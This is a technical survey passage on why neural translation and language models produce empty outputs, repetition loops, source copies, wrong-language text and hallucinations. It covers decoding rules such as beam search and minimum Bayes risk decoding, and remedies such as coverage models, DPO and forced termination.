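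The complete word scores higher than the fragment even though it seems to be a continuation of it. The word may begin with different tokens from the fragment, since a model can often split the same word in several ways, or length normalization may raise its score. Mercado-Campos and Palmer list both tokenization and length normalization among the factors that determine whether the failure occurs, so the best beam size for their system may not suit another.

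## What do inadequate translations look like when they are not empty?

Users rarely see an empty translation, because a narrow beam usually drops it at the first step. They are more likely to receive text that looks like a translation but conveys the source's meaning poorly. The table gives one example of each common failure.

| Failure | What the system received | What it produced |
| --- | --- | --- |
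| Omission | An English report on the new Formula 1 season, its first race and the drivers Mansell and Senna | A Japanese sentence saying only that the season is starting |
| Early truncation | A long text to translate into Irish | A translation that stops partway |
| Source copying | "Warm in winter and cool in summer, Fen said", to translate into German | The same English sentence |
| Wrong language | An English sentence about the Home Office, to translate into Turkish | A correct translation into French |
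| Unrelated text | A Kanuri sentence about time limits on surveillance, to translate into English | "The people have ten fingers and ten toes", and so on |
| Repetition | A Chinese sentence about airports forced to close | An English sentence with "close" twice |

The omission, copying and wrong-language examples come from Liu, Ghosh and Jiang (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation*. The Kanuri sentence comes from a test of commercial systems, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*

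Some of these failures are easy to detect automatically. A language detector catches most copied and wrong-language output, a length comparison catches severe truncation, and a count of repeated phrases catches loops. A missing clause or a fluent but unrelated sentence is harder to detect, because a program has to compare the meaning of the source and the translation.

### Keeping track of what has been translated

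According to *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation* (Tu, Lu and colleagues, 2016), the network translates some words twice and leaves out others because it keeps no record of which source words it has already translated. In the airport example, it translated *guānbì* ("close") twice and left out *bèipò* ("were forced to").

The older statistical systems that had to translate every part of the source kept a record of which words they had translated. For a four-word sentence, the record began as 0, 0, 0, 0 and became 0, 1, 1, 0 once the system had translated the second and third words. The system could not translate those words again.

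A neural model has no moment at which it "translates" a particular source word. For each word it writes, it spreads attention over the whole source sentence, with weights that add up to one. Tu and colleagues therefore added up the attention that each source word had received:

$$C_{i,j} = \frac{1}{\Phi_j}\sum_{k=1}^{i}\alpha_{k,j}$$

Here α is the attention to source word *j* while the model writes output word *k*, and *C* is the coverage of that source word after *i* output words. Φ is the network's estimate of how many output words that source word should produce. Ideally it would be 1 for *jīchǎng* ("airports") and 3 for *bèipò*.

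With invented attention weights, the record after the model has written "airports closed" looks like this:

| Word written | *jīchǎng* | *bèipò* | *guānbì* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| airports | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| closed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Coverage | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.9 |

The network uses the coverage values as an extra input when it computes the next attention weights, so it can learn to attend less to words it has already covered. The weights add up to one, so less attention to *guānbì* leaves more for *bèipò*. This can reduce both repetition and omission.

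The method improved translation from Chinese to English. Another 2016 paper, *Coverage Embedding Models for Neural Machine Translation*, also improved Chinese-English translation, using a record for each source word. The record starts full and changes as the translation proceeds.

Attention is only a rough measure of what the model has translated, because the hidden state of a source word also contains information about its neighbors. Tu and colleagues added a training penalty that pushed each source word's total attention toward its expected number of output words. This slightly improved the match between source and output words but made the translations worse.

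Coverage models also fit poorly with current systems. Stahlberg points out that they rely on a single set of attention weights between source and output, whereas a transformer has several.

### Why do wide beams copy the source?

Training data collected from the web contains sentence pairs in which the "translation" is a copy of the source sentence. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) found in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* that such copies made up 1.1 to 2.0 percent of the pairs in two standard datasets. They counted a pair as a copy if the two sentences shared at least half of their combined vocabulary, ignoring numbers and punctuation.

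Copies were more common in the output of their English-French model than in its training data, and the rate rose with beam size, from 2.6 percent of outputs with greedy decoding to 2.9 percent at a beam size of 5 and 3.5 percent at 20. Wide beams account for only part of the problem here, since greedy decoding already produced too many copies.

Ott and colleagues tested the effect of copies directly by taking English-German data that had none and replacing a random share of the translations with their source sentences. With 1 percent copies, BLEU fell by 3.3 points at a beam size of 20. With 10 percent, it fell by more than half at every beam size they tried above 1.

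The probabilities explain why copying affects wide beams most. The model gives the first word of a copy a low probability, which matches the share of copies in its training data. But after about three copied words, the probability it gives to copying the rest is close to 1.

Suppose the first token of a copy has a probability of 0.01 and each later one 0.99, while every token of the correct translation has 0.75. These invented figures give the following totals:

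| Length in tokens | Copy | Correct translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.0091 | 0.056 |
| 17 | 0.0085 | 0.0075 |
| 30 | 0.0075 | 0.0002 |

Greedy decoding never starts copying the source sentence. For any sentence of 17 tokens or more, beam search returns the copy if the beam is wide enough to keep it through the first few steps.

A wide beam finds empty outputs in much the same way as it finds copies, since both start with an improbable token and lose little or no probability afterwards. Length normalization does not help against copies, though, because a copy is about as long as a translation. Ott and colleagues used normalized scores. This may be why they blame copies for much of the damage from wide beams, while studies that used raw scores found empty outputs.

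Minimum Bayes risk decoding copies the source much less often than beam search does. It draws many translations at random and returns the one most similar to the others. A few copies among the samples have little in common with the real translations, so the rule seldom chooses one. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) compared the two rules on models trained with added copies. When about 10 percent of the training pairs were copies, beam search copied the source in around 50 percent of its outputs and minimum Bayes risk decoding in under 10 percent. The paper concludes that beam search is at least partly responsible for the copying, which researchers usually attribute to the model or its training.

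### Fluent text unrelated to the source

Researchers call a translation a hallucination when it is not faithful to the source, but they differ on which translations qualify. In 2021, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt distinguished detached hallucinations, which are fluent but unrelated to the source, from oscillatory hallucinations, which keep repeating a phrase. A program can detect oscillatory hallucinations by counting phrases, provided it also checks whether the source repeats itself.

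Language models produce different kinds of hallucinations from conventional translation models, according to a 2023 study by Guerreiro and colleagues quoted in *Synthetic Fluency* (Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2025). The language models' hallucinations include output in the wrong language, text that continues too long and failed attempts to translate.

Hallucination remains common in languages with little training data. Bansal and colleagues tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on sentences about the COVID-19 pandemic. When the language models translated into English from Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, or Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad, some outputs had nothing to do with the source. Others were on topic but gave different information, or translated the source and then added to it.

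Sometimes one recognizable word seems to have determined the whole output. Gemini turned a Kanuri sentence about Panama's face mask rules into one about the Panama Papers and hidden wealth. Other errors were dangerous, such as the translation of a Dinka passage about antiseptic soap as an instruction to kill people.

Four people rated a small sample of the English translations against human references. For Gemini's translations from Dinka, they found critical errors in 38 to 60 percent of 42 sentences, depending on the rater. The rate was 7 percent for Lingala and at most 2.4 percent for Hindi. Critical errors included hallucinations, incomprehensible text and dangerous mistranslations, so the rate of hallucination alone would be lower.

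Some users also received no text, for reasons unrelated to length bias. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4-mini used many tokens on low-resource languages and then returned blank output. OpenAI's content filters also wrongly blocked many translations into English, including 34 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's translations from Dinka. Bansal and colleagues could not tell whether the filters had misclassified harmless text or correctly flagged hateful hallucinations.

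A hallucination can be as small as one word. Castilho and colleagues had two versions of ChatGPT translate scientific and technical texts into Irish and counted the nouns and verbs that do not exist. GPT-4 produced 0.86 per 1,000 tokens and its smaller Mini version produced 2.14. Many looked like real Irish words. For example, GPT-4 translated "we sequenced" as *shraitheamar*, the noun *sraith* ("series") with a correct past-tense verb ending.

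### Output in the wrong language

Liu and colleagues ran eight systems on English sentences that contain idioms and other fixed verb phrases. They used a language detector to find outputs that were not in the requested language, including untranslated English. Two systems built on language models failed especially often:

| Target language | LLaMAX3 | GemmaX2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German | 16.0% | 14.6% |
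| Spanish | under 10% | 53.2% |
| Czech | 14.0% | 75.7% |
| Turkish | 99.9% | 74.9% |
| Japanese | 99.8% | 78.7% |

Rates close to 100 percent suggest a systematic cause, such as an instruction the model was not trained to follow, rather than thousands of separate mistakes. The only older-style system with a high rate was an Opus model, at 62.7 percent for Turkish. That model covers the whole Turkic language family, so it may have written in a related language instead.

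Quality scores can leave out these failures. GemmaX2 had the best average on one of the two automatic measures, but Liu and colleagues excluded its wrong-language outputs and warn that its score is not directly comparable with the others.

A system can also switch languages within a sentence. When translating into Czech, LLaMAX3 copied the English words "Prior to becoming a Volunteer, I was a" and then continued in Czech. It also mistranslated the person's job, using *řezník* (butcher) for a theater worker who was a cloth cutter.

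Models also confuse closely related languages. Bansal and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini wrote Sorani Kurdish when asked for Kurmanji, although the two use different scripts. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini wrote Kurmanji correctly.

### Training a model to finish the translation

Language models often translate single sentences well but stop early on longer texts. Castilho and colleagues had to divide a talk into three parts because the Mini model tended to stop before the end.

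Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025), in *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, found the same fault in GaMS-9B-Instruct, a Slovene language model. They suspect its instruction tuning is responsible, because every translation example in it was a single sentence and the model may have learned that translations should be short. They found that errors were rarer on shorter texts, which fits this explanation, but they did not test it by tuning a model on longer examples.

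They corrected the fault with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same input, one better than the other. For a better output *y*₊ and a worse output *y*₋, the loss is:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better output and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.63 with β = 0.1, the value Vajda and colleagues chose.

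DPO can therefore compare a complete translation directly with a truncated one.

No person had to judge the pairs. Vajda and colleagues had GaMS and a second model, EuroLLM, translate Wikipedia and news articles. If one translation was complete and the other was less than half as long as the source, the complete one counted as better. A language detector identified the pairs in which only one output was in Slovene, and an automatic quality score ranked most of the rest. They then tested the models on new Wikipedia articles:

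| Model | Wrong language | Truncated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GaMS before DPO | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| GaMS after DPO | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| EuroLLM | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Only 3 percent of the roughly 35,000 training pairs targeted truncation, so other pairs may have contributed to the improvement. The test articles also resembled the training articles. The 50 percent threshold misses a translation that leaves out only the last third.

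### Can a model fail to start translating?

A model that copies its source text may be able to translate but fail to start. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal signal that starts a translation in Gemma-2-2B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is meant to stand for one recognizable concept or function. For Gemma-2-2B, the autoencoder turns the 2,304 numbers in each layer's hidden state into 16,384 features.

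Wu and colleagues first selected the 1,004 features that were active in at least 60 percent of 98 English-Chinese translation prompts. They then kept only groups of features that all pushed the hidden state in nearly the same direction, which left 45.

Removing the selected features in layer 25 raised the hallucination rate by 48 percentage points, while removing features that had failed the direction test had little effect. "Hallucination" here includes empty, copied and wrong-language output, and a language model judged each case.

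Doubling the activity of a single feature in layer 12 had the opposite effect:

| Translation from English to | Hallucinations before | Hallucinations after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 19.2% | 10.4% |
| Japanese | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| Russian | 29.5% | 16.4% |
| Arabic | 42.5% | 29.5% |

The researchers found the feature using only Chinese translations, so its effect on the other languages is good evidence that it promotes translation in general. For the same reason, it probably cannot make the model write Turkish rather than French. The combined rate does not show which kinds of failure became rarer.

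Amplifying the feature made the model begin more of its answers with a heading such as "Translation:". In Arabic, the share rose from 46 to 77 percent. Wu and colleagues argue that writing the heading commits the model to the task. This is plausible, but the feature could also increase headings and correct translations independently. Vajda and colleagues treated the same kind of heading as an error, and about a fifth of their training pairs taught the model to omit it. If the heading helps the model start translating, a program could keep it during generation and delete it afterwards.

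Changing features while a model runs is too slow for everyday use, so Wu and colleagues used the features to choose training data instead. From 100,000 English-Chinese pairs, they selected 20,000 good translations whose prompts activated the features least. Training on these lowered Gemma-2-2B's hallucination rate from 19.2 to 0.9 percent, while training on 20,000 random pairs lowered it to 3.6 percent, so most of the gain came from ordinary training on translations.

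Data selected using the small model's features also helped the larger Gemma-2-9B, where the rate fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 4.2 percent for random data. The selected data gave no advantage for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose rate was 0.3 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for random data.

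## Are repetition and emptiness the same failure?

A search for high-probability text can return either an endless repetition loop or an empty output, sometimes from the same model. Both outputs avoid tokens that are hard to predict. An empty output contains only the end-of-sequence token, and a loop consists mostly of copies of earlier text.

### Which output wins?

Suppose an invented model gives four possible outputs these log-probabilities:

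| Output | Log-probability per token | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty output | −9.2 for the end token | −9.2 |
| Sensible text of 50 tokens | −1 | −50 |
| Loop of 50 tokens | −1 for the first 10, −0.01 for the other 40 | −10.4 |
| Sensible answer of 5 tokens | −1 | −5 |

A log-probability of −0.01 is a probability of 0.99, a level that repeated tokens can reach through self-reinforcement.

If the output has to be 50 tokens long, the loop scores highest by a wide margin. If the length is free but the request needs a long answer, the empty output scores slightly higher than the loop. If five tokens are enough, the sensible answer scores higher than both. At −1 per token, a sensible text scores higher than the empty output only if it is at most nine tokens long.

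The loop's total log-probability leaves out the end token because a length limit cut the text off. If the end token has a probability of 0.001 inside the loop, including it lowers the total to −17.3. Stopping one repetition earlier would raise the total slightly, so a long loop is unlikely to be the most probable output when there is no length limit.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step and does not compare the total probabilities of whole outputs. It does not choose the end token at the first step because that token's probability is only 0.0001, and it cannot leave the loop once every repeated token has a probability of 0.99.

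Length normalization, the usual correction for short translations, again changes which output scores highest. Per token, the loop scores −0.21, both sensible texts −1 and the empty output −9.2. The empty output now ranks last, but the loop ranks above the correct five-token answer. This matters less in translation, where loops are rare.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) includes a real case in which the empty output is the most probable. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, a translation model gave the empty output a log-probability of −7.91. The best 12-token translation, a fluent sentence that mentions the bombing and the four deaths, had −9.60. This translation was still more probable than the best translations of 6, 8 and 10 tokens, so shorter outputs were not always more probable.

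Loops can also score highest when the length is fixed. *Learning to Decode for Future Success* (2017) reports that when a response had to continue past its natural end, beam search filled the extra space with repetitions such as "go, go, go". Yoshida and colleagues saw no such repetition at fixed lengths of up to 12 tokens, but the loop in the example has no advantage that early either, since it starts to pull ahead only at its eleventh token.

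### What happens to GPT-2 as the beam widens?

On the unicorn story, GPT-2 Large looped at a beam size of 32 and stopped immediately at 64 or more. Only the beam size differed, so the search must have caused the change. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL, which has twice as many parameters, also stopped immediately at those beam sizes.

Across many prompts, the average length of the output fell steadily as the beam widened. The number of different three-token sequences stayed about the same, far below the number in human text. Wider beams therefore shortened the output without making it more varied.

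GPT-2's probabilities suggest why empty outputs are a particular risk in open-ended writing. Its perplexity of 12.38 on human text corresponds to an average log-probability of −2.5 per token. At that rate, an empty output with a log-probability of −9.2 would be more probable than a typical human continuation as short as four tokens. In Shi and colleagues' German-English model, by contrast, correct translations remained more probable than the empty output up to a length of roughly 20 tokens.

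The two failures can also occur in the same text. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, trained a medium-sized GPT-2 further on stories and used Holtzman and colleagues' definition of a loop:

| Decoding | Average length in tokens | Texts ending in a loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 922 | 98.5% |
| Beam size 5 | 287 | 90.7% |
| Beam size 10 | 248 | 88.0% |
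| Ancestral sampling | 579 | 0.1% |

Beam search produced texts less than half as long as the random samples, yet about nine in ten of them still ended in a loop. In translation, summarization and dialogue, fewer than 1 percent of outputs looped. But those tasks also used different models and training data, so the comparison cannot show which difference explains the lower rate.

### How much does the input decide?

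In *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, Riley and Chiang (2022) varied only the amount of information in the input. They used German-English and Chinese-English translations of TED talks, with just over 200,000 training pairs for each language pair. They cut every source sentence to a fixed percentage of its length and left the English translations complete. The percentages ran from 0 to 100 in steps of ten.

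With 100 percent of the source, the task is ordinary translation. At 10 percent, the model receives only the first few words and must generate the rest, which is closer to writing a story. Riley and Chiang trained a separate transformer for each percentage, with the same settings and three random starts. They used no length normalization and stopped outputs at 300 tokens. With the full source and a beam size of 4, the models scored 34.7 BLEU from German and 17.5 from Chinese.

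Repetition increased smoothly as the source got shorter. With complete sentences, the models repeated themselves about as much as the human translations did. With only 10 percent of the source, the repetition was obvious.

One test sentence compares the life expectancy of a child born in New Delhi today with that of the world's richest man a century ago. With the full source, the model translated it well. With 30 percent of the source, it wrote that the child would be born in "a new world" and used that phrase four times. With 10 percent, it wrote "a child" eight times and stopped.

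Length bias also became worse with less of the source, which surprised Riley and Chiang because earlier work had treated it mainly as a translation problem. With little of the source, greedy outputs were much longer than the human translations and wide-beam outputs were much shorter. With the full source, outputs were only slightly too short, and beam size mattered less. Riley and Chiang suggest that researchers may have overlooked length bias in stories because they usually generate stories by sampling.

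Riley and Chiang drew 1,000 random samples for each test sentence. At every percentage, the samples contained about as much repetition as human text and were nearly the right length. Both failures therefore depended on searching for probable outputs.

Label smoothing also spread the probability over more outputs, but it had almost no effect on repetition or on the length of beam search outputs. The results therefore do not show that every increase in uncertainty causes both failures. Smoothing did make empty translations more common in other experiments, but those experiments searched exactly, used very wide beams or scored the empty output directly, so they could detect empty outputs that an ordinary beam drops.

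Grammar correction provides a test at the other extreme, because an incorrect sentence usually has few good corrections. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared grammar correction with translation using the same type of transformer. Translation quality peaked at a beam size of 4 and then fell sharply. Correction quality leveled off after a beam size of 10 and did not fall, although beam search always found the most probable output at larger sizes. The model gave its best correction a probability of 40 percent on average, so the empty output is unlikely to be the most probable one.

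The same pattern appears across prompts within one language model. Yoshida and colleagues found the exact modes of LLaMA-7B, a model without instruction tuning, for 1,000 instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7 percent of them, and most of the instructions with non-empty modes asked for a fact with a single answer. In Alpaca and Guanaco, two instruction-tuned versions of the model, 16 and 7.7 percent of the modes were empty, mostly for open-ended prompts.

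### A small model with both failures

Riley and Chiang point out that a unigram model, in which the probability of each token is the same at every step, has both failures. Here is an invented one:

| Token | "the" | "cat" | "sat" | End token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The empty output has a probability of 0.01. It is the mode, because every other complete text also needs the end token, and its probability is multiplied by those of its other tokens, which are all below one. Greedy decoding instead repeats "the" forever.

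Riley and Chiang suggest that neural models may fail in a similar way because they do not respond enough to context. This is plausible for emptiness, since the end token's probability at the first step hardly depends on the source sentence. It fits loops less well, because earlier copies of a word in a neural model raise the probability of the next copy, whereas "the" in the unigram model has a probability of 0.50 however often it has appeared.

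### Can a model that always stops produce endless text?

Ancestral sampling from the unigram model produces 100 tokens on average, including the end token, and stops with probability one. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 keeps the three words but discards the end token, so it never stops.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that the same thing can happen with a neural network whose scores depend on all the earlier tokens. The proof has four steps:

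1. In many networks, the numbers in the hidden state cannot exceed a fixed size. The raw scores are then limited too, so the end token's probability never falls below some minimum ξ.
2. The chance that a random sample runs past *t* tokens is at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ, which approaches zero. With ξ = 0.001, the chance of passing 10,000 tokens is at most about 0.005 percent. The model itself therefore stops with probability one.
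3. It is possible to build such a network so that every ordinary token always has a positive score and the end token always has a negative one. The end token then ranks last at every step.
4. A decoding rule that leaves out even the lowest-ranked token can never select the end token. Its output is endless, although the model gives endless texts a total probability of zero.

The result covers greedy decoding, beam search, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling. It shows that endless text is possible, but not that trained models produce it.

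To check this, Welleck and colleagues trained two older types of recurrent network, a simple one and an LSTM, on Wikipedia sentences. They counted continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training example. With greedy decoding, 12.4 percent of the simple network's continuations and 1.5 percent of the LSTM's got that long. With a beam size of 4, the figures were 0.25 percent and almost zero. With ancestral sampling, every continuation ended before the limit. A small GPT-2 reached its limit in 37.9 percent of greedy continuations, but that limit was only 500 tokens, so some might have ended later.

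### Forcing the text to end

Welleck and colleagues modify top-k and nucleus sampling to keep the end token among the candidates at every step. The text can still loop, but it eventually stops. This does not help greedy decoding, which stops only when the end token ranks first.

For greedy decoding and beam search, they changed the model so that the end token's probability can only rise. After *t* steps, it is at least:

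$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$$

With ε = 0.0025, the value used for GPT-2, the end token's minimum probability passes one half after 277 tokens. The end token is then more probable than all the other tokens combined, so greedy decoding must select it. No continuation reached the 500-token limit, but perplexity rose from 20.9 to 27.3.

Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model*, attribute the loss to the rule that the probability of ending can never fall. A text may end after "I am a boy", but it is much less likely to end right after ", and you" is added. Their version keeps the rising minimum but lets the probability rise or fall above it.

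With ε = 0.00001, this version of GPT-2 had a perplexity of 20.69, compared with 20.72 for the ordinary model. But 23 percent of its greedy continuations exceeded 1,000 tokens, compared with 27 percent for the ordinary model, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. With such a small ε, the minimum passes one half only after about 69,000 tokens, and GPT-2 can handle only 1,024. A larger ε of 0.0005 cut the share of continuations over 1,000 tokens to 7 percent but raised perplexity to 21.63.

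Changing the decoding rule worked better. When Choi and colleagues sampled from the two most probable tokens at each step, none of the ordinary GPT-2's continuations exceeded 1,000 tokens. With beam search at a beam size of 4, only 3 percent did. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) also describes beam search as a way to escape greedy decoding's loops.

### Same pressure, different causes

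Repetition and emptiness are different failures that the same search can expose. Each hard-to-predict token lowers the probability of ordinary text, and the drop is larger when the input allows many continuations. After the first few copies in a loop, further repetition lowers the probability only slightly. In an empty output, only the end token lowers it.

Loops and empty outputs have high probability for different reasons. A loop depends on copying earlier output, so hiding or penalizing that output can break it. An empty output has nothing to copy, and it scores highest because the model assigns too much probability to the shared end token at the first step.

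A remedy for one failure can therefore make the other worse. Length normalization penalizes the empty output but favors long loops. The guaranteed ending does the opposite. With ε = 0.0025, the end token's log-probability is at least −6.0 from the first step, which would raise the empty output in the opening example from −9.2 to −6.0 and give it a much larger lead over the loop.

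## Does a bad most probable output show that the model is bad?

Empty translations and repetition loops suggest a simple argument against the models that produce them:

1. A good model gives better texts higher probabilities.
2. Many models give an empty or looping text a higher probability than any good one.
3. Those models are therefore bad.

Stahlberg and Byrne accept this argument for translation. They describe their results as a "massive failure of neural models in properly accounting for adequacy".

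The likelihood objective rewards a model for matching how often people write each text, not for ranking texts by quality. Ranking an empty translation above a full one is a model error whatever its cause, but the model's probabilities could still match how often people write each translation. If they don't, the model also has what one could call an estimation error.

Defenders of the models argue that the most probable output could be bad even if a model had no estimation errors. Their reasons are that any single text is rare, the training data contain noise, and people tend to avoid the obvious.

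### When the most probable outcome is a rare one

Suppose a coin lands on heads 60 percent of the time and someone flips it 100 times. Heads is more probable on each flip, so the most probable sequence is 100 heads in a row.

| Heads in the sequence | Probability of one such sequence | Number of such sequences | Total probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ |
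| 70 | 3.4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 1% |
| 60 | 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 8% |

*Making the Most of your Model* gives the example of 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The all-heads sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but it will almost certainly never occur. The number of heads falls between 50 and 70 about 97 percent of the time. Even a perfect model of the coin would have all heads as its most probable output.

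Statisticians call an outcome typical if its probability is close to what one should expect from the distribution:

$$\left|-\log P(x) - H\right| < \varepsilon$$

*H* is the entropy, the average of −log *P* over all outcomes, and ε is a small number. For the 100 flips, *H* is 67.3, and a sequence with 60 heads has the same −log *P*. The mode, all heads, has a −log *P* of 51.1, so it is too probable to be typical.

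In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz apply this reasoning to translation. They trained transformers in both directions between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, then drew 1,000 ancestral samples for each test sentence. The ranges below cover all six directions.

| Measure | Held-out training data | Separate test sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of the total probability covered by the samples | 16.4–57.8% | 0.2–9.1% |
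| Sentences for which all 1,000 samples differed | 3.3–37.0% | 41.5–87.3% |
| Sentences whose samples included the beam search output | 54.3–92.2% | 4.8–49.3% |
| Sentences whose samples included an empty output | 7.2–29.1% | 2.8–33.3% |

The model spreads probability over so many translations that even the beam search output is often missing from 1,000 samples. Among sentences for which an empty output appeared at least once, it appeared about 1.2 times per 1,000 samples on average. Including the sentences for which it never appeared, the rate was no more than about 0.4 per 1,000.

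Eikema and Aziz also compared the samples with human translations. The samples were about the right length and used words and word pairs much as people do, whereas beam search outputs were usually shorter and less like the training data. They conclude that the search for probable outputs is at least partly responsible for length bias.

The samples show that the model is accurate about translations in general, but these statistics could not reveal an error in the probability it assigns to the empty output. If one translation in 10,000 is empty and the rest average 25 words, the empty one lowers the average length by only 0.0025 words.

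### Choosing the output that agrees with the others

If the mode is unrepresentative, a decoding rule should use more of the distribution. Eikema and Aziz recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses the candidate most similar, on average, to a set of random samples:

$$y^* = \underset{h}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} u(y_s, h)$$

Here the *y*'s are *S* samples, *h* is a candidate taken from the same samples, and *u* measures how similar two texts are.

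The "Hallo zusammen" example shows the effect. Here *u* is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts, or 1 if both texts are empty. The table weights each comparison by the exact probabilities instead of using samples, and treats all remaining outputs as sharing no words with these five.

| Output | Probability | Average similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty output | 0.20 | 0.20 |
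| hello all | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| hi all | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| hi | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| hello | 0.12 | 0.24 |

"Hello all" scores highest because it also gets credit for its similarity to "hi all" and "hello". The empty output resembles only itself and scores lowest. If *u* gave credit only for exact matches, each output's score would be its own probability, and the empty output would again score highest. Searching for the mode is therefore a special case of this rule in which even a nearly identical translation gets no credit.

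The next table shows how Eikema and Aziz's methods scored on the separate test sets. METEOR is an automatic measure of similarity to a human translation, and higher is better.

| Method | German and English | Nepali or Sinhala and English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One random sample | 23.6 | 21.8 |
| Beam search | 37.1 | 24.3 |
| Minimum Bayes risk, 30 samples | 34.4 | 26.0 |
| Best of 30 samples, chosen using the human translation | 38.3 | 28.9 |

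On the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, minimum Bayes risk decoding scored higher than beam search only when translating out of English, although the paper describes it as consistently better for these languages. Into English, it scored slightly lower, at 16.6 against 17.2 from Nepali and 17.7 against 18.4 from Sinhala. The comparison also favors minimum Bayes risk decoding because it chose translations using METEOR, the same metric used to grade them. Beam search on models trained with label smoothing averaged 25.9 for these languages, almost the same as the 26.0 for minimum Bayes risk decoding.

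Single samples never scored higher than beam search, and between German and English they scored far lower. These low scores don't necessarily show that the model is bad, because a sample from a perfect model would resemble a second human translation, which might also differ a lot from the first. Eikema and Aziz use single samples to examine the distribution and do not propose them as finished translations.

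GPT-2 provides clearer evidence of estimation errors, since its random samples were much less predictable than human text.

### How much noise does it take?

The rarity of the most probable output does not explain why it is bad. A series of coin flips that all land heads is unusual but still a valid result, whereas an empty text is not a translation. Yoshida and colleagues argue that the training data contain some bad outputs, and that very few are enough to make the most probable output bad.

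Suppose an input has *N* equally probable good outputs and *M* equally probable bad ones, and a share ε of the training examples is bad. Each good output has a probability of (1 − ε)/*N*, and each bad one has ε/*M*. A bad output is the mode when:

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{M} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{N} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \varepsilon > \frac{M}{M+N}$$

With ten bad outputs, the threshold falls quickly as the number of good ones rises:

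| Good outputs | Share of bad examples needed |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 1/3 |
| 1,000 | about 1/100 |
| 1 million | about 1/100,000 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ |

A short sentence might have 20 good translations. A text with 100 independent choices between two equally good wordings has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, the number Yoshida and colleagues use to illustrate how many abstracts a scientific paper could have. If one training abstract in a trillion were bad, a perfect model's most probable output would be bad, although random sampling would produce a bad abstract only once in a trillion draws.

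The mode is more often empty for long sentences and open-ended requests because each further choice of wording multiplies the number of good outputs that share the probability, while there is only one empty output. Copies of the source sentence have the same advantage.

Other kinds of noise make random samples worse but don't affect the mode. Suppose each word in a collection of 100-word stories has a 10 percent chance of a spelling mistake. Random samples from a perfect model would contain ten mistakes on average, and only about one sample in 38,000 would contain none. The mode would have no mistakes, because the correct spelling is the most probable version of every word.

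Real translation data contain empty outputs. Europarl, a widely used collection of European Parliament texts, has 1.9 million German-English pairs. *Making the Most of your Model* found that the English side is empty in about 0.39 percent of them. No other English text in the collection is as common. At that rate, if a sentence has more than about 255 equally probable good translations, the empty output is more probable than any one of them. Eight choices between two wordings are enough to produce that many. The rate may be lower for long sentences, since half of the German texts with no translation had 35 characters or fewer.

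The same reasoning may apply to loops. GPT-2's random samples ended in loops no more often than human texts did, so the model does not seem to give loops too much probability in total. But that total is divided among only a few loops, while the probability of ordinary prose is spread over an enormous number of texts, so a single loop can be more probable than any single ordinary text. A typical 200-token text from beam search has a probability of around 10⁻³⁴, and nobody could collect enough web pages to check whether that is too high for a particular loop.

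### What if the training data contain no empty translations?

Developers often delete pairs with an empty side before training, and Shi and colleagues' training data contained none. A perfect model of such data would give the empty translation zero probability.

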